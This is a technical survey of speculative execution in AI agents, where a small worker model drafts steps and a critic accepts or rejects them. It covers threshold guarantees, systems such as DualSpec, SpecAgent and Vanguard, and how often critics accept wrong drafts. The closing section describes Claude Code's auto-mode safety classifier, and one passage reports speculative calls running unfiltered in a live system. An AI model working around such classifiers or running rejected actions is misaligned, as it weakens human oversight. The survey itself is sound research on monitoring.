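Suppose checking a draft incurs a loss of 1, accepting a wrong draft a loss of 10, and rejecting a right one a loss of 2.5. If a draft has probability w of being right, accepting it has an expected loss of 10 × (1 − w) and rejecting it has an expected loss of 2.5 × w. The policy with the lowest expected loss is to accept drafts with w above 0.9, reject those with w below 0.4, and check the rest. If checking incurred a loss of more than 2, it would never be the best choice, and a single threshold at 0.8 would separate rejection from acceptance. The paper proves that a policy with two thresholds is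 optimal if the scores are calibrated.

Since real scores often aren't calibrated, the paper also gives an algorithm that adjusts both thresholds during use. The user sets one target for the false acceptance rate and another for the false rejection rate. If the target for false acceptances is 15%, the upper threshold goes up by 0.85 of a unit when the better check finds a wrong draft that scored above it, and down by 0.15 of a unit when the wrong draft scored below it. These movements cancel out when 15% of wrong drafts score above the threshold.

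For this to work, the system has to check a small random sample of the drafts it accepts confidently. Otherwise, if the threshold slipped too low, wrong drafts would get through and the system would never get the results it needs to raise it again. The algorithm gives these checks extra weight to make up for their rarity.

The guarantee holds for any sequence of tasks, any worker and any critic. At a chosen confidence level, each error rate stays below its target plus a slack term that shrinks as results accumulate. With a 10% chance of auditing each confident decision, a step size of 0.05 and 95% confidence, the slack is 35 percentage points after 1,000 wrong drafts and 10 after 10,000. A 15% target therefore guarantees only that the false acceptance rate is below 50% after 1,000 wrong drafts. In the experiments, the error rates settled near a 15% target, so the formula is probably pessimistic.

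On small Sudoku puzzles, checking every proposed digit solved 44.2% of the puzzles with 5.3 checks per puzzle. The algorithm solved 43.1% with 2.9 checks when both targets were 1%, and 39.0% with 1.2 checks when both were 10%. Using the score alone, without these checks, solved 33.6%. The algorithm saved fewer checks on the hardest maths problems, where it reached 60% accuracy with 2 checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8 checks.

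The guarantee has two weaknesses. The error rates are averages over all drafts, so a system can meet its target by doing very well on easy tasks and badly on hard ones. The guarantee also assumes the better check is always right. DualSpec has no such check, because having a large model write its own search query doesn't show whether the worker's query was wrong.

### Stopping a run that is going to fail

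A threshold can also decide whether to abandon a run altogether. This makes false rejections much more serious, and repeated testing makes them more common. If each step of a good run has an independent 5% chance of a false rejection, 64% of good runs with 20 steps will have at least one.

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, designed a test for this situation. It takes the scores so far, S₁ to S_t, and computes how much more typical they are of failing runs than of successful ones:

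M_t = p(S₁, …, S_t | failure) / p(S₁, …, S_t | success)

These probabilities are unknown, so the method estimates the ratio from past runs with a simple classifier for each step. It raises an alarm as soon as M_t exceeds a limit. To set the limit, it records the highest M_t in each of a separate group of successful runs and picks a value that few of these maxima exceed. Using the maximum accounts for the fact that M_t is tested repeatedly during a run.

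This guarantees a bound on false alarms. For example, with 95% confidence, the test will stop no more than 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. The guarantee holds even if the critic is poor or the estimated ratio is inaccurate, provided the successful runs used to set the limit are independent and come from the same distribution as later ones. These settings require at least 59 successful runs, and with fewer the method never raises an alarm. The method doesn't need labels for individual steps, so it could work for DualSpec, where only the final answers have labels.

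The guarantee limits only false alarms, so a test that never raised an alarm would satisfy it while letting every bad run through. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, with a limit of 40% on false alarms, E-valuator stopped 78% of the failing runs and 31% of the successful ones. The critic's raw score with a threshold of 0.4 stopped 84% of the failing runs, but also 60% of the successful ones, which is over the limit. Sadhuka and colleagues point out that swapping the roles of success and failure gives a test that controls missed failures instead. This version suits someone who worries mainly about false acceptances, but it doesn't limit how many good runs are stopped.

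### Guarantees on the drafts that get through

Another group of methods sets a threshold once, from labelled examples, and limits the error rate on new cases. "Error rate" can mean several things. In the earlier example of 1,000 drafts, the critic accepted 60 wrong ones, which is 6% of all the drafts, 7.7% of the accepted drafts and 30% of the wrong drafts. A critic could therefore meet an 8% limit on either of the first two measures and still accept 30% of the wrong drafts.

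Conformal risk control can limit the expected share of problems on which the system accepts a wrong answer. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) works through a case with 300 labelled maths problems and a target of 6.5%. The threshold has to be high enough that the system accepts a wrong answer on at most 18 of the 300. A new problem could add one more error, making at most 19 in 301. Each of the 301 is equally likely to be the new one, so the expected error rate is at most 19/301, or 6.3%. This assumes exchangeability, meaning that the labelled and new problems could have come in any order with equal probability. The assumption fails if the new problems are harder. The limit is also an average over possible sets of problems, so the error rate on a particular batch can be higher.

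*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) limits the share of accepted items that are wrong. For each threshold on a list fixed in advance, it counts the labelled examples that are accepted and the errors among them, then calculates the highest true error rate plausible given those counts. It chooses a threshold whose upper limit is within the target. The true error rate is then within the target with a stated confidence, such as 95%, if the labelled examples are independent draws from the same distribution as the cases in use.

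A single threshold needs 59 accepted drafts without an error to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of accepted drafts are wrong. If ten candidate thresholds share the 5% risk of a false guarantee, each needs 104. *Certified by Abstention* (2026) gives the same figure of 104 error-free solutions for a 5% target. For four of its seven models, the calibration set had fewer than 104 problems in total, and at this target every method accepted less than 0.1% of the solutions.

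Testing the thresholds in a fixed order reduces the requirement. In the version that *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes, the risk of a false guarantee doesn't have to be divided among the candidate thresholds. The usual method is to stop at the first threshold that fails.

Several papers apply these ideas to language models as judges. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), an uncertain judge searches the web and tries again, then gives no verdict if it is still uncertain. The threshold limits the error rate among the verdicts the judge does give. *SCOPE* (2026) provides a similar guarantee for judges that pick the better of two answers, assuming exchangeability. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends such guarantees to more than two candidates, which is closer to Vanguard's choice among four drafts.

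In a system with a fallback, a limit on errors in accepted drafts doesn't cover the steps the large model writes. If the large model is right on 90% of the 220 rejected steps in the example, it adds 22 wrong steps to the 60 the critic let through. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) notes that a system can trivially satisfy the paper's guarantee by always abstaining. The equivalent for DualSpec is to have the large model rewrite every step.

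Agents also break the assumption that examples are independent, because each step depends on the ones before it. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) treats a whole labelled solution as one example, so the steps inside it can depend on each other in any way. This makes the sample much smaller, since 50 runs of 20 steps count as 50 examples rather than 1,000. With a 5% target and 50 runs, the threshold may let through an error in at most one run.

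The average error rate can also be low even when errors are frequent where they do the most harm. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) divides an agent's tool calls into fields and gives each type of field its own threshold and error limit. In a payment, for example, the recipient's account could have a much stricter limit than the accompanying message. This fits the cost rule, under which L depends on the action. But a limit of 1% requires at least 99 labelled examples of that type of field, and the method pools high-risk types that are too rare to certify separately.

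*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) tests thresholds during use instead of relying on a fixed calibration set, and its guarantee holds at every moment. But it needs a correct verdict on every draft, including the ones it rejects, which is realistic for code with a test suite but not for web searches.

Even with enough labels, scores collected from an agent at one threshold may not represent the drafts that the critic checks at another. Changing the threshold changes which steps the large model rewrites, and so which pages the agent reads and which drafts the worker writes next. A set of separate questions doesn't have this problem. A careful designer would choose τ from one set of runs, then run the agent at that value on new tasks and count the errors again.

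## What happens after the verdict, and what checking saves

Drafts that pass the threshold run, and the rest go to the fallback. An accepted draft saves the time the large model would have spent writing the step. A rejected draft makes the step slower than if the large model had written it from the start, because the system has already spent time drafting and checking.

### One step through DualSpec

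DualSpec starts each step by producing two drafts in parallel. The small model reasons and then proposes an action, while the large model proposes one with its reasoning switched off. If the small model proposes a search, the critic gets that draft along with its reasoning. If the small model proposes opening a page, the critic usually gets the large model's draft instead.

The exception is when the small model has written more than a set amount of reasoning before choosing a page. The system then keeps the small model's draft, because Zhong and colleagues found that long reasoning often sums up what the agent has learned so far, which later steps may need.

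The rule comes from the GAIA test mentioned earlier, in which the small model wrote all the searches. The other runs also changed how the agent wrote one kind of action and left the rest to the large model with reasoning. The table gives the share of correct final answers for two pairs of models, one with 72 and 8 billion parameters and the other with 32 and 4 billion.

| What changed | 72B and 8B | 32B and 4B |
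|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.1% | 29.1% |
| Small model with reasoning writes the searches | 63.1% | 29.1% |
| Large model without reasoning writes the searches | 57.3% | 23.3% |
| Small model with reasoning chooses the pages | 56.3% | 22.3% |
| Large model without reasoning chooses the pages | 64.1% | 28.2% |

The larger drops are only six or seven questions each, so none is convincing alone, but both pairs of models show the same pattern. The pattern is also plausible, because turning a vague aim into a good query takes more thought than recognising the right link.

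The search for the station's architect had a margin of 1.39. With a threshold of 1, the search runs, its results go into the context with the small model's reasoning, and the next step begins. The large model has read the draft and written one short action, which the system threw away, but it hasn't done any reasoning, which is the slow part. With a threshold of 2, the system discards the draft, the large model reasons through the step from the start, and its action runs without a second check.

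When the draft opens a page, the critic is usually judging a suggestion that the same large model just made. A rejection then only adds more thinking by that model, rather than bringing in a better one.

### Several steps before a check

Wang and colleagues' system, SpecAgent, lets the worker look things up freely but requires a review before it changes anything. Each later step in a draft is therefore based on real results, and the critic gets the whole segment at once, ending with the action that is waiting for review.

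In the paper's illustration, a customer wants a refund. The worker finds the customer's account, gets the order, checks the returns policy and proposes an exchange. The critic reads all four steps in one pass. It accepts the three lookups but rejects the exchange, because the customer asked for a refund and the order still qualifies for one. Its verdict also includes the correct tool call, which the system runs instead, and the worker continues from there.

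If the critic's replacement is a valid call, the repair needs no further work from the large model. Otherwise, the large model takes one ordinary turn, with the reason for the rejection included in its input. Nothing reviews the repair in either case.

Wang and colleagues also tried making every repair a separate turn. Success on retail tasks fell from 87.7% to 82.5%. This is odd because the large model reasons before a separate repair but not when it gives a verdict. They don't explain the drop.

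A cheaper design would send the rejected action back to the model that proposed it. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this on airline and retail tasks with two models, of 20 and 9 billion parameters. In each run, a single model planned, acted and checked its own actions. After a rejection, it saw the criticism and tried again, up to three times per turn. Among tasks with at least one rejection, the success rate ranged from 21% for the larger model on the simpler tasks to almost zero on retail tasks. The checks also doubled or nearly tripled the number of tokens used.

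Tasks where the critic rejects proposals are probably harder, so the rejections didn't necessarily cause these failures. Still, the results suggest that catching a mistake is of little use if the weaker model can't propose anything better. After three rejections, the system ran the last proposal anyway. That keeps an experiment moving, but it would defeat the purpose of checking payments, because a rejected payment could still go through.

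### Why reversibility should decide when to check

If the worker looks up the wrong order, the system can delete the lookup from the history and try again, because the lookup didn't change the order. But editing the history won't restore an order the worker cancelled by mistake. Wang and colleagues conclude that the check belongs just before the first action that changes something. An earlier check uses the large model on steps the system could still undo, and a later one can't prevent the damage.

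*Look Before You Leap* (2026) makes a similar argument. Checking actions before they run will sometimes block a valid one, but the agent can recover from that, whereas it may never recover from running a wrong one.

Wang and colleagues found an example of what can happen without this precaution when they compared SpecAgent with the system in *Speculative Actions*, by Ye, Ahuja and colleagues. That system starts calls early based on a guess and, like LEAP, uses the results only if the guess is right. Since a guess can be wrong, Ye and colleagues allow early calls only if they are harmless to repeat, reversible or confined to a sandbox. With these limits, they cut running time by up to 20%.

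The code they released had no such filter when Wang and colleagues adapted it to customer service. It guessed the customer's next message, and calls based on that guess ran in the live system. The success rate on retail tasks was 48.5%, compared with 80.4% for the small worker alone. Wang and colleagues didn't trace the cause of the drop. Unwanted changes to orders may explain part of it, but the code also put the results of wrong guesses into the agent's context, which could have misled the agent.

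Engineers can also make more actions reversible. *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) runs a coding agent's predicted commands in a private copy of its files. A test suite that writes to disk is then safe to start early, because deleting the copy undoes its changes. The system uses the results only if the main model then issues the same command and the files that the command read haven't changed. The agents worked about 1.3 times as fast. A copy can't contain the effects of some actions, such as restarting a shared service or submitting the final work, so the system doesn't start those early.

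It isn't always clear whether an action only reads data or also changes something. A lookup can leave a trace in an access log, as Wang and colleagues point out. They let the worker send replies to customers without review, although nobody can unsend a reply, because replies don't change the database and holding them for review more than tripled the number of calls to the large model. This is reasonable with simulated customers, but a wrong promise to a real one could be expensive.

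### What passes unreviewed

If the worker makes six lookups in a row without proposing a change (eight on one benchmark), SpecAgent adds them to the history without review. The critic can reject only steps in the current segment, so those lookups stay in the history, even though they are reversible in principle. Even when the critic reviews a segment, its instructions for customer service allow it to reject a completed lookup only if the call itself was invalid.

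In customer service, leaving lookups and replies unchecked seems to do little harm. Wang and colleagues tried having the critic review every segment, including those with only lookups, and separately tried holding replies for review as well. Both changes lowered success and made tasks take 2.5 to 3 times as long, which is slower than using the large model for everything. An irrelevant lookup rarely causes a wrong refund, and the critic still checks the refund itself against the full history.

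Web research is different because nearly every step is a lookup. Suppose the agent confuses the poet's two towns. Under SpecAgent's rule, every search about the wrong station would run unreviewed until the agent proposed its final answer. The critic might catch the mistake then, since the page that names both towns is still in the history, but the searches would already be wasted. DualSpec checks every step, so it could stop the first wrong search. The case for checking a lookup therefore depends on how much work a mistake would waste, which can be a lot even when the lookup changes nothing permanently.

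Skipping reviews can also reduce accuracy. In *Speculative Macro Commit for Faster Tool-Using Agents* (Liu, Kundu and Beerel, 2026), a small model runs ahead in a copy of the environment. If the large model's next action matches the small model's first drafted action, and the draft follows a routine that was common in past runs, the system can accept the following steps without checking each one with the large model. It first checks that the drafted work isn't out of date. On AppWorld, it also rejects irreversible or unknown calls.

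With these safeguards, success on telecom support tasks stayed at 99.5% and running time fell by 19%. A simpler version skipped the checks and accepted any step that fitted a common routine. Its success rate fell to 96.5%, which means about seven times as many failed tasks.

### The time condition

Mao and colleagues give a simple condition for when this arrangement saves time. Let d be the time to draft a step, j the time to judge it, w the time the large model needs to write a step, and a the share of steps accepted. The average time per step is

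d + j + (1 − a) × w

This is less than w if

d + j < a × w

Suppose drafting takes 1 second, judging takes 0.5 seconds, a large-model step takes 4 seconds, and the critic accepts 80% of the drafts. A step then takes 1.5 seconds if the draft is accepted and 5.5 if it is rejected, for an average of 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.3 seconds, compared with 4 for the large model alone. The system is faster than the large model only if the critic accepts more than 37.5% of the drafts, and it would be only 2.7 times as fast if the critic accepted all of them. If the large model took just 1.8 seconds per step, the system would be slightly slower than the large model alone at the same 80% acceptance rate.

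Vanguard's measured times, in seconds, are much closer to the limit than this example:

| | Mind2Web | AndroidControl |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting four candidates | 1.26 | 1.57 |
| Judging them | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| One step by the 8B model | 2.98 | 2.50 |
| Share of steps accepted | 76% | 81% |
| Drafting plus judging (d + j) | 1.82 | 1.99 |
| Time saved on accepted steps (a × w) | 2.26 | 2.02 |

On AndroidControl, the condition holds by 0.03 seconds. In timed runs, Vanguard was 1.15 to 1.17 times as fast as the 8B model on Mind2Web and 1.06 times as fast on AndroidControl. With a slower 27B model as the fallback, it was 1.33 to 1.36 times as fast as that model alone. Each accepted draft saves more time when the large model is slower.

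The condition assumes that checking doesn't change the number of steps in a task. When Mao and colleagues ran Vanguard in live phone apps, it took less time per step than the 8B model (2.79 seconds against 2.99), but its runs averaged one step longer, which cancelled the saving.

The calculation is different for SpecAgent because a rejection also discards the drafted steps that follow. If a segment has n steps and the critic accepts each with probability p, the segment adds an average of 1 + p + p² + … + pⁿ⁻¹ steps to the history, counting the repair. With n = 4, the average is 3.4 steps if p = 0.9 and 1.9 if p = 0.5.

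Now measure time in large-model steps. Say that a worker step takes 0.3, a verdict takes 0.7, and half of the repairs need a separate turn, which takes 1. The time per useful step is

(0.3n + 0.7 + 0.5 × (1 − pⁿ)) / (1 + p + … + pⁿ⁻¹)

This comes to 0.60 when p = 0.9 and 1.26 when p = 0.5, so a worker that is wrong half the time would make the agent slower than the large model alone. The numbers are invented, but the formula follows from Wang and colleagues' analysis.

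### Measured results

In tests with three pairs of models, DualSpec achieved speedups of 1.33 to 3.28 times, with an average of about two. The worker in the best pair had 30 billion parameters but used only about 3 billion for each token, so it drafted quickly and also needed fewer rewrites.

On GAIA, the 72B and 8B pair answered 63.1% of the questions correctly, the same as the 72B model alone, and took 58% as long. But with 103 questions, the sampling error is about nine points either way, so the pair could actually be several points less accurate. DualSpec also matched or slightly beat the large model in the three other comparisons reported with exact figures, which is somewhat reassuring.

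Another DualSpec experiment varied which model wrote the drafts and kept the critic in place. On GAIA, the same pair got 59.2% right when all the drafts came from the large model without reasoning, and 56.3% when they all came from the small model. DualSpec's mixture of the two beat both alternatives in all four comparisons, but often by little, with a lead of one or two points on the second benchmark.

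Wang and colleagues tested SpecAgent with a 4-billion-parameter worker and a 397-billion-parameter critic. The table shows the share of tasks solved, as well as the time and estimated computation relative to using the large model alone. The airline and retail tasks come from τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service. AutomationBench consists of long business workflows, and VitaBench consists of food-delivery requests.

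| | Worker alone | SpecAgent | Large model alone | Time | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 80.0% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 41% | +30% |
| Retail | 80.4% | 87.7% | 88.6% | 54% | +38% |
| AutomationBench | 6.8% | 10.5% | 15.2% | 57% | +38% |
| VitaBench | 34.0% | 44.5% | 48.0% | 69% | +87% |

The τ²-Bench results are good, but the worker alone was already within six to eight points of the large model. The difference between SpecAgent and the large model is uncertain by about five points either way on airline tasks and four on retail. On AutomationBench, a harder test, SpecAgent closed only 44% of the gap between the worker and the large model. The critic rejected more of the worker's drafts there, and most repairs needed a separate turn.

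The arithmetic rises because the large model has to process more new input. The prompts for reviewing and repairing have different openings, so the server can't reuse its work on one for the other. On VitaBench, the large model processed about 28,400 new input tokens per task, compared with 12,500 when it worked alone. Wang and colleagues estimate that, on their hardware, the extra arithmetic would start to add time once the server handled more than about 37 requests at once.

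SpecAgent was also tested with the worker on a single desktop graphics card and three large models accessed over the internet. It cut spending on the large models by 19 to 41% and closed 53 to 75% of the gap in quality. But it saved almost no time with one of the large models and was slower with the other two, because the small worker, running on slow hardware, took about as long per task as the hosted models.

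### Whether the critic's score adds anything

Vanguard, unusually, improved on the large model. On Mind2Web, its 2-billion-parameter worker produced four drafts per step, and the 8B model wrote 24% of the steps. This setup got 66.6% of steps right, against 63.8% for the 8B model alone. Of the 1,795 steps, Vanguard got 156 right that the 8B model got wrong, and the reverse happened on 105, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). Vanguard also did better on the household tasks, with 77.4% against 74.2%. Its 2.2-point lead on AndroidControl could be due to chance.

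Vanguard's accuracy is partly due to its critic, Jev, since the system got only 65.3% on Mind2Web with the 8B model as critic. Jev also improves the 8B model's own results. On part of Mind2Web, Mao and colleagues had the 8B model write four drafts and Jev choose among them, with no fallback. Accuracy rose from 64.4% to 71.1%, compared with 66.5% for Vanguard on the same steps, but each step took about 1.36 times as long as an ordinary 8B step. Someone who cares more about accuracy than speed might therefore do better to have Jev choose among several drafts from the 8B model.

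Any system that sends a quarter of its steps to a better model should improve, even if it picks those steps blindly. To see how much the score contributes, Mao and colleagues ran a version in which Jev still chose the best of the four drafts, but the system sent steps to the 8B model at random, at the same rate as Vanguard:

| | Mind2Web | AndroidControl |
|---|---|---|
| One draft, no fallback | 43.2% | 32.4% |
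| Best of four drafts, no fallback | 57.4% | 44.4% |
| Best of four drafts, random fallback | 58.9% | 45.1% |
| Best of four drafts, fallback on low scores | 66.6% | 51.0% |
| *(8B model working alone)* | 63.8% | 48.8% |

Random fallback adds only 1.5 points on Mind2Web, while using the score to decide when to fall back adds 9.2. This is strong evidence that the score identifies the steps where the worker needs help. Of the 432 steps that Vanguard sent to the 8B model, 189 went from wrong to right, compared with about 71 if the steps had been chosen at random. Vanguard discarded 55 drafts that were already right, while random fallback would have discarded about 248.

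Zhong and colleagues report no such control for DualSpec. They show that accuracy rises as the large model rewrites more steps, but it would probably also rise if the system chose those steps at random, because the large model with reasoning writes better steps than the drafts it replaces. So it is unclear how much of the 63.1% on GAIA comes from the critic's judgement and how much from the large model reasoning through about a fifth of the steps. Running DualSpec with a random number in place of the score, set to reject one step in five, would show how much the critic's judgement adds.

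## How often critics judge correctly

The random-fallback test shows that Vanguard's score helps, but a system's success rate depends on the worker, the critic and the fallback together. To measure the critic alone, researchers have to give it drafts already labeled correct or incorrect and count false acceptances and false rejections separately.

A critic's overall accuracy can hide how often it accepts wrong drafts. The critic in the earlier example accepts 90% of right drafts and 30% of wrong ones. If the worker is right 80% of the time, this critic judges 86% of drafts correctly, compared with 80% for a critic that accepts everything. If the worker is right 95% of the time, this critic judges 89% correctly, and the one that accepts everything scores higher, at 95%, even though it accepts every wrong draft.

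Many researchers therefore report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right drafts accepted and the share of wrong drafts rejected. Whatever the share of right drafts, a critic that accepts everything scores 50%, and the example critic scores 80%. But the average doesn't show which kind of error a critic makes. For example, a critic that scores 56% may accept 98% of right drafts and 86% of wrong ones.

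The names of the errors can also be misleading. Some papers call accepting a wrong answer a false positive, while others call it a false negative because they define a positive as the critic flagging an error.

### Fifteen models judging one another

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models answer problems and then judge each other's answers. The models were GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The problems came from 12 benchmarks, with 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 in general knowledge and 901 in logic and reading. Each model answered every problem 64 times, to measure how strong the models were and how hard the problems were. The critics then judged eight answers per model and problem, half of them correct where possible, and wrote out their reasoning before each verdict.

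Critics accepted more of the right answers on easier problems. This is probably because a critic tends to solve the problem itself and compare results, so it rejects a right answer when its own is wrong. In one case, a small model correctly gave a probability of 1/3, but GPT-4o got 1/5 and marked the answer wrong. On hard problems, 39% of GPT-4o's false rejections contained this kind of mistake.

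The share of wrong answers the critics caught depended on which model had written them, while the difficulty of the problem had no consistent effect. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from Qwen3-32B. This comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the gap is not only due to the stronger model failing on harder problems. Weaker models make more obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves.

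This is encouraging for systems with a small worker, though a 32% false acceptance rate is still high for a critic nine times the worker's size. It is less encouraging for page openings in DualSpec, where the critic usually judges a draft from a model its own size.

A stronger critic helped most on problems of medium difficulty. Averaged over all problems, balanced accuracy rose almost in a straight line with the critic's own ability to solve them, but the pattern changed when Zhou and colleagues split the problems by difficulty:

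- On medium problems, which the models solved 40 to 50% of the time, the correlation between solving and judging was above 0.9.
- On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65%. In one group of hard problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet they judged almost equally well.
- On the easiest mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their balanced accuracy differed by about 10 points.

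On some hard logic problems, critics did worse than a coin toss. This can happen when a critic accepts only answers that match its own. If each question has three options and the critic always picks a wrong one, it rejects every right answer and accepts about half of the wrong ones, because there are only two wrong options. Its balanced accuracy is then 25%.

Zhou and colleagues also filtered answers, keeping only those the critic accepted. On fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering with GPT-4o narrowed the accuracy gap between Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B from 10.3 points to 2.5. Qwen2.5-7B was about as useful a filter as GPT-4o when the problems were very easy or very hard, or when the answers came from strong models, but only because neither critic improved accuracy by more than about 10 points in those cases.

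One of their comparisons is close to the tradeoff DualSpec aims for. On the same fairly easy problems, Qwen3-4B was right 93.8% of the time and GPT-4o 95.2%. When GPT-4o filtered Qwen3-4B's answers, accuracy was 95.4%, and GPT-4o wrote 193 tokens per answer checked, compared with 482 per answer when it solved the problems itself. The filter still left most of the mistakes, lowering the error rate only from 6.2% to 4.6%.

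The main trends held for a critic with 235 billion parameters, for two other prompts and for two critics that reason at length. The trends may well hold for agents too, but the rates probably won't, because these critics, unlike DualSpec's, reasoned before judging and judged whole answers to problems with a single correct result.

### Single steps in mathematics

ProcessBench asks a critic to find the first wrong step in a solution and combines both kinds of error in one score. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a harder successor, makes it possible to separate them. It uses 80 recent problems from competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad, with solutions written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Human experts spent over 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps of 200 solutions and marked 58% of the steps right.

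For each of 29 critics, Pandit and colleagues report the ordinary average A of two rates, the share of correct steps accepted and the share of incorrect steps rejected. They also report the harmonic mean F, which is low if either rate is low. The two rates are A + √(A(A − F)) and A − √(A(A − F)), but these formulas don't show which rate is which. In the table, the higher rate is assumed to be for correct steps, because Pandit and colleagues found that weak critics marked nearly every step as correct.

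| Critic | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 21% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 56% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93% | 62% |
| Qwen3-32B | 92% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 88% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97% | 85% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 86% |

These critics are all fairly good at accepting right steps, but their false acceptance rates range from 21% to 86%. Accuracy alone could hide this difference. If 95% of the steps were right and the critics' error rates stayed the same, GPT-4.1 would have an accuracy of 94.0% and GPT-5 93.5%, even though GPT-4.1 accepts four times as many wrong steps.

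Some of the false acceptances may be less serious than they look. The graders marked a step wrong if it built on an earlier mistake, even if the step itself was sound. A critic that accepts such a step, such as a sensible search for the wrong railway station, has still failed, but it may have missed only one mistake rather than several.

Size alone doesn't explain the ranking. Qwen2.5-72B accepted more wrong steps than Qwen2.5-14B, and Qwen3-32B did no better than Qwen3-8B. But on ProcessBench, Mao and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B scored 11 points higher than Qwen3-8B when asked whether the latest step was correct. This difference between the results fits what Zhou and colleagues found, that stronger critics gain little on hard problems, though the different prompts may also have contributed.

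Good results on ProcessBench did not reliably predict good results on Hard2Verify, which has harder problems and solutions written by stronger models. A process reward model with 72 billion parameters scored 78.3 on ProcessBench and 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify.

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports that newer critics still accept some wrong proofs, though it tested them on only 21 research-level proofs. When asked directly, GPT-5.4 and Codex 5.4 accepted some of the same invalid proofs in all three trials, so repeating the question and taking a vote wouldn't have caught them. A version that went through the proofs sentence by sentence made the same kind of mistake.

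### Single steps by agents

The counts that Mao and colleagues report for Vanguard make it possible to work out both error rates for an agent's actions. On Mind2Web, Jev's preferred draft was right on about 1,030 of the 1,795 steps and wrong on the other 765. It rejected 432 drafts, of which only 55 were right, so it must have accepted about 388 wrong ones. The same calculation works for the other two tasks:

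| | Mind2Web | AndroidControl | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right drafts rejected | 5% | 6% | 12% |
| Wrong drafts accepted | 51% | 71% | 33% |
| Wrong drafts accepted if rejections were random | 76% | 81% | 72% |
| Wrong drafts accepted (count) | 388 | 207 | 180 |
| Of these, steps the 8B model got right | 105 | 31 | 73 |

On phone tasks, the critic was only modestly better than random rejection at stopping wrong drafts. Still, Mao and colleagues found that it was more accurate on these tasks than most of the other judges they tried, and that it matched the rest.

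These rates depend on the set-up as well as the critic. Each draft was the one the critic rated highest out of up to four candidates, the benchmarks count some reasonable actions as wrong, and the thresholds were fairly lenient, at 0.5 or slightly lower.

The last row helps explain how Vanguard can accept so many wrong drafts and still match or beat the 8B model. On phones, the 8B model would have corrected only 31 of the 207 wrong drafts that the critic accepted. It was also wrong on the other 176, at least by the benchmark's standard, so rejecting those drafts would have taken more time without improving the score. A better fallback model would correct more of the 207 drafts, so accepting them would mean missing more correct actions.

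A critic can also be far too strict. Mao and colleagues ran full episodes of BabyAI, a simulated room in which an agent has to reach or pick up an object. In one task, the 8B critic sent 90% of decisions back to the 8B model, and the agent completed 63 of 100 episodes. When Jev was the critic, it sent back only 25%, and the agent completed 86. In the other task, the 8B critic sent back 83% and the agent completed 53 episodes, while Jev again sent back 25% and the agent completed 65. Many of the decisions the 8B critic rejected were therefore probably good enough.

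### Larger critics and specialised ones

Mao and colleagues also compared critics of different sizes, using the same drafts and sending about the same share of steps to the 8B model. The first row shows the result, calculated from their figures, for a system that picks both the draft and the steps to rewrite at random.

| Critic | Mind2Web: steps right | AndroidControl: steps right |
|---|---|---|
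| Random choices | 48.5% | 35.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 55.0% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65.3% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 66.6% | 49.0% |
| Jev | 66.6% | 51.0% |
| *(8B model working alone)* | 63.8% | 48.8% |

Even the 2B model, which had written the drafts, chose better than chance. On websites, going from 2B to 8B added 10.3 points, and going from 8B to 32B added only 1.3. On phones, the first increase added 2.3 points and the second added 5.0. There is no obvious size beyond which a larger critic stops being worthwhile.

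The 2B and 8B models differ in more than size. The 2B model judged its own drafts, and a model may miss mistakes in its own work that another model of the same size would notice. Comparing the 8B and 32B models shows the effect of size better, because both judged another model's drafts and were asked exactly Vanguard's question.

Across model families, size is an even weaker guide to how well a critic judges. With Gemma-3-27B as both critic and fallback, the system got 63.0% of the Mind2Web steps right, compared with 65.3% when Qwen3-VL-8B had both roles. Alone, the two models do the task about equally well (64.1% and 63.8%), so the difference probably comes from how well they judge.

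Specialised training doesn't guarantee a good critic. A system using GUI-Critic-R1, a critic with 7 billion parameters, reached only 57.0% on Mind2Web and 42.5% on AndroidControl.

A process reward model trained on visual reasoning did worse still. On AndroidControl, with its threshold set to send about 28% of the steps to the 8B model, the system got 30.9% right, compared with 32.4% for the small worker with no critic. But it matched Jev on MathVista's maths problems with figures, so a critic's record on mathematics is weak evidence of how well it will judge clicks.

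### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic uses a similar critic in Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude Code used to ask the user before running most commands, and users approved 93% of the requests. In auto mode, a second model called the classifier decides instead. File reads and edits inside the project mostly skip the check, while shell commands and other actions that could do more damage go through it.

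The classifier checks whether a command is dangerous and whether the user authorised it, not whether it is the best next step, so a harmless but pointless command should pass. When the classifier blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and tries something else, without a stronger model taking over. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code normally goes back to asking the user.

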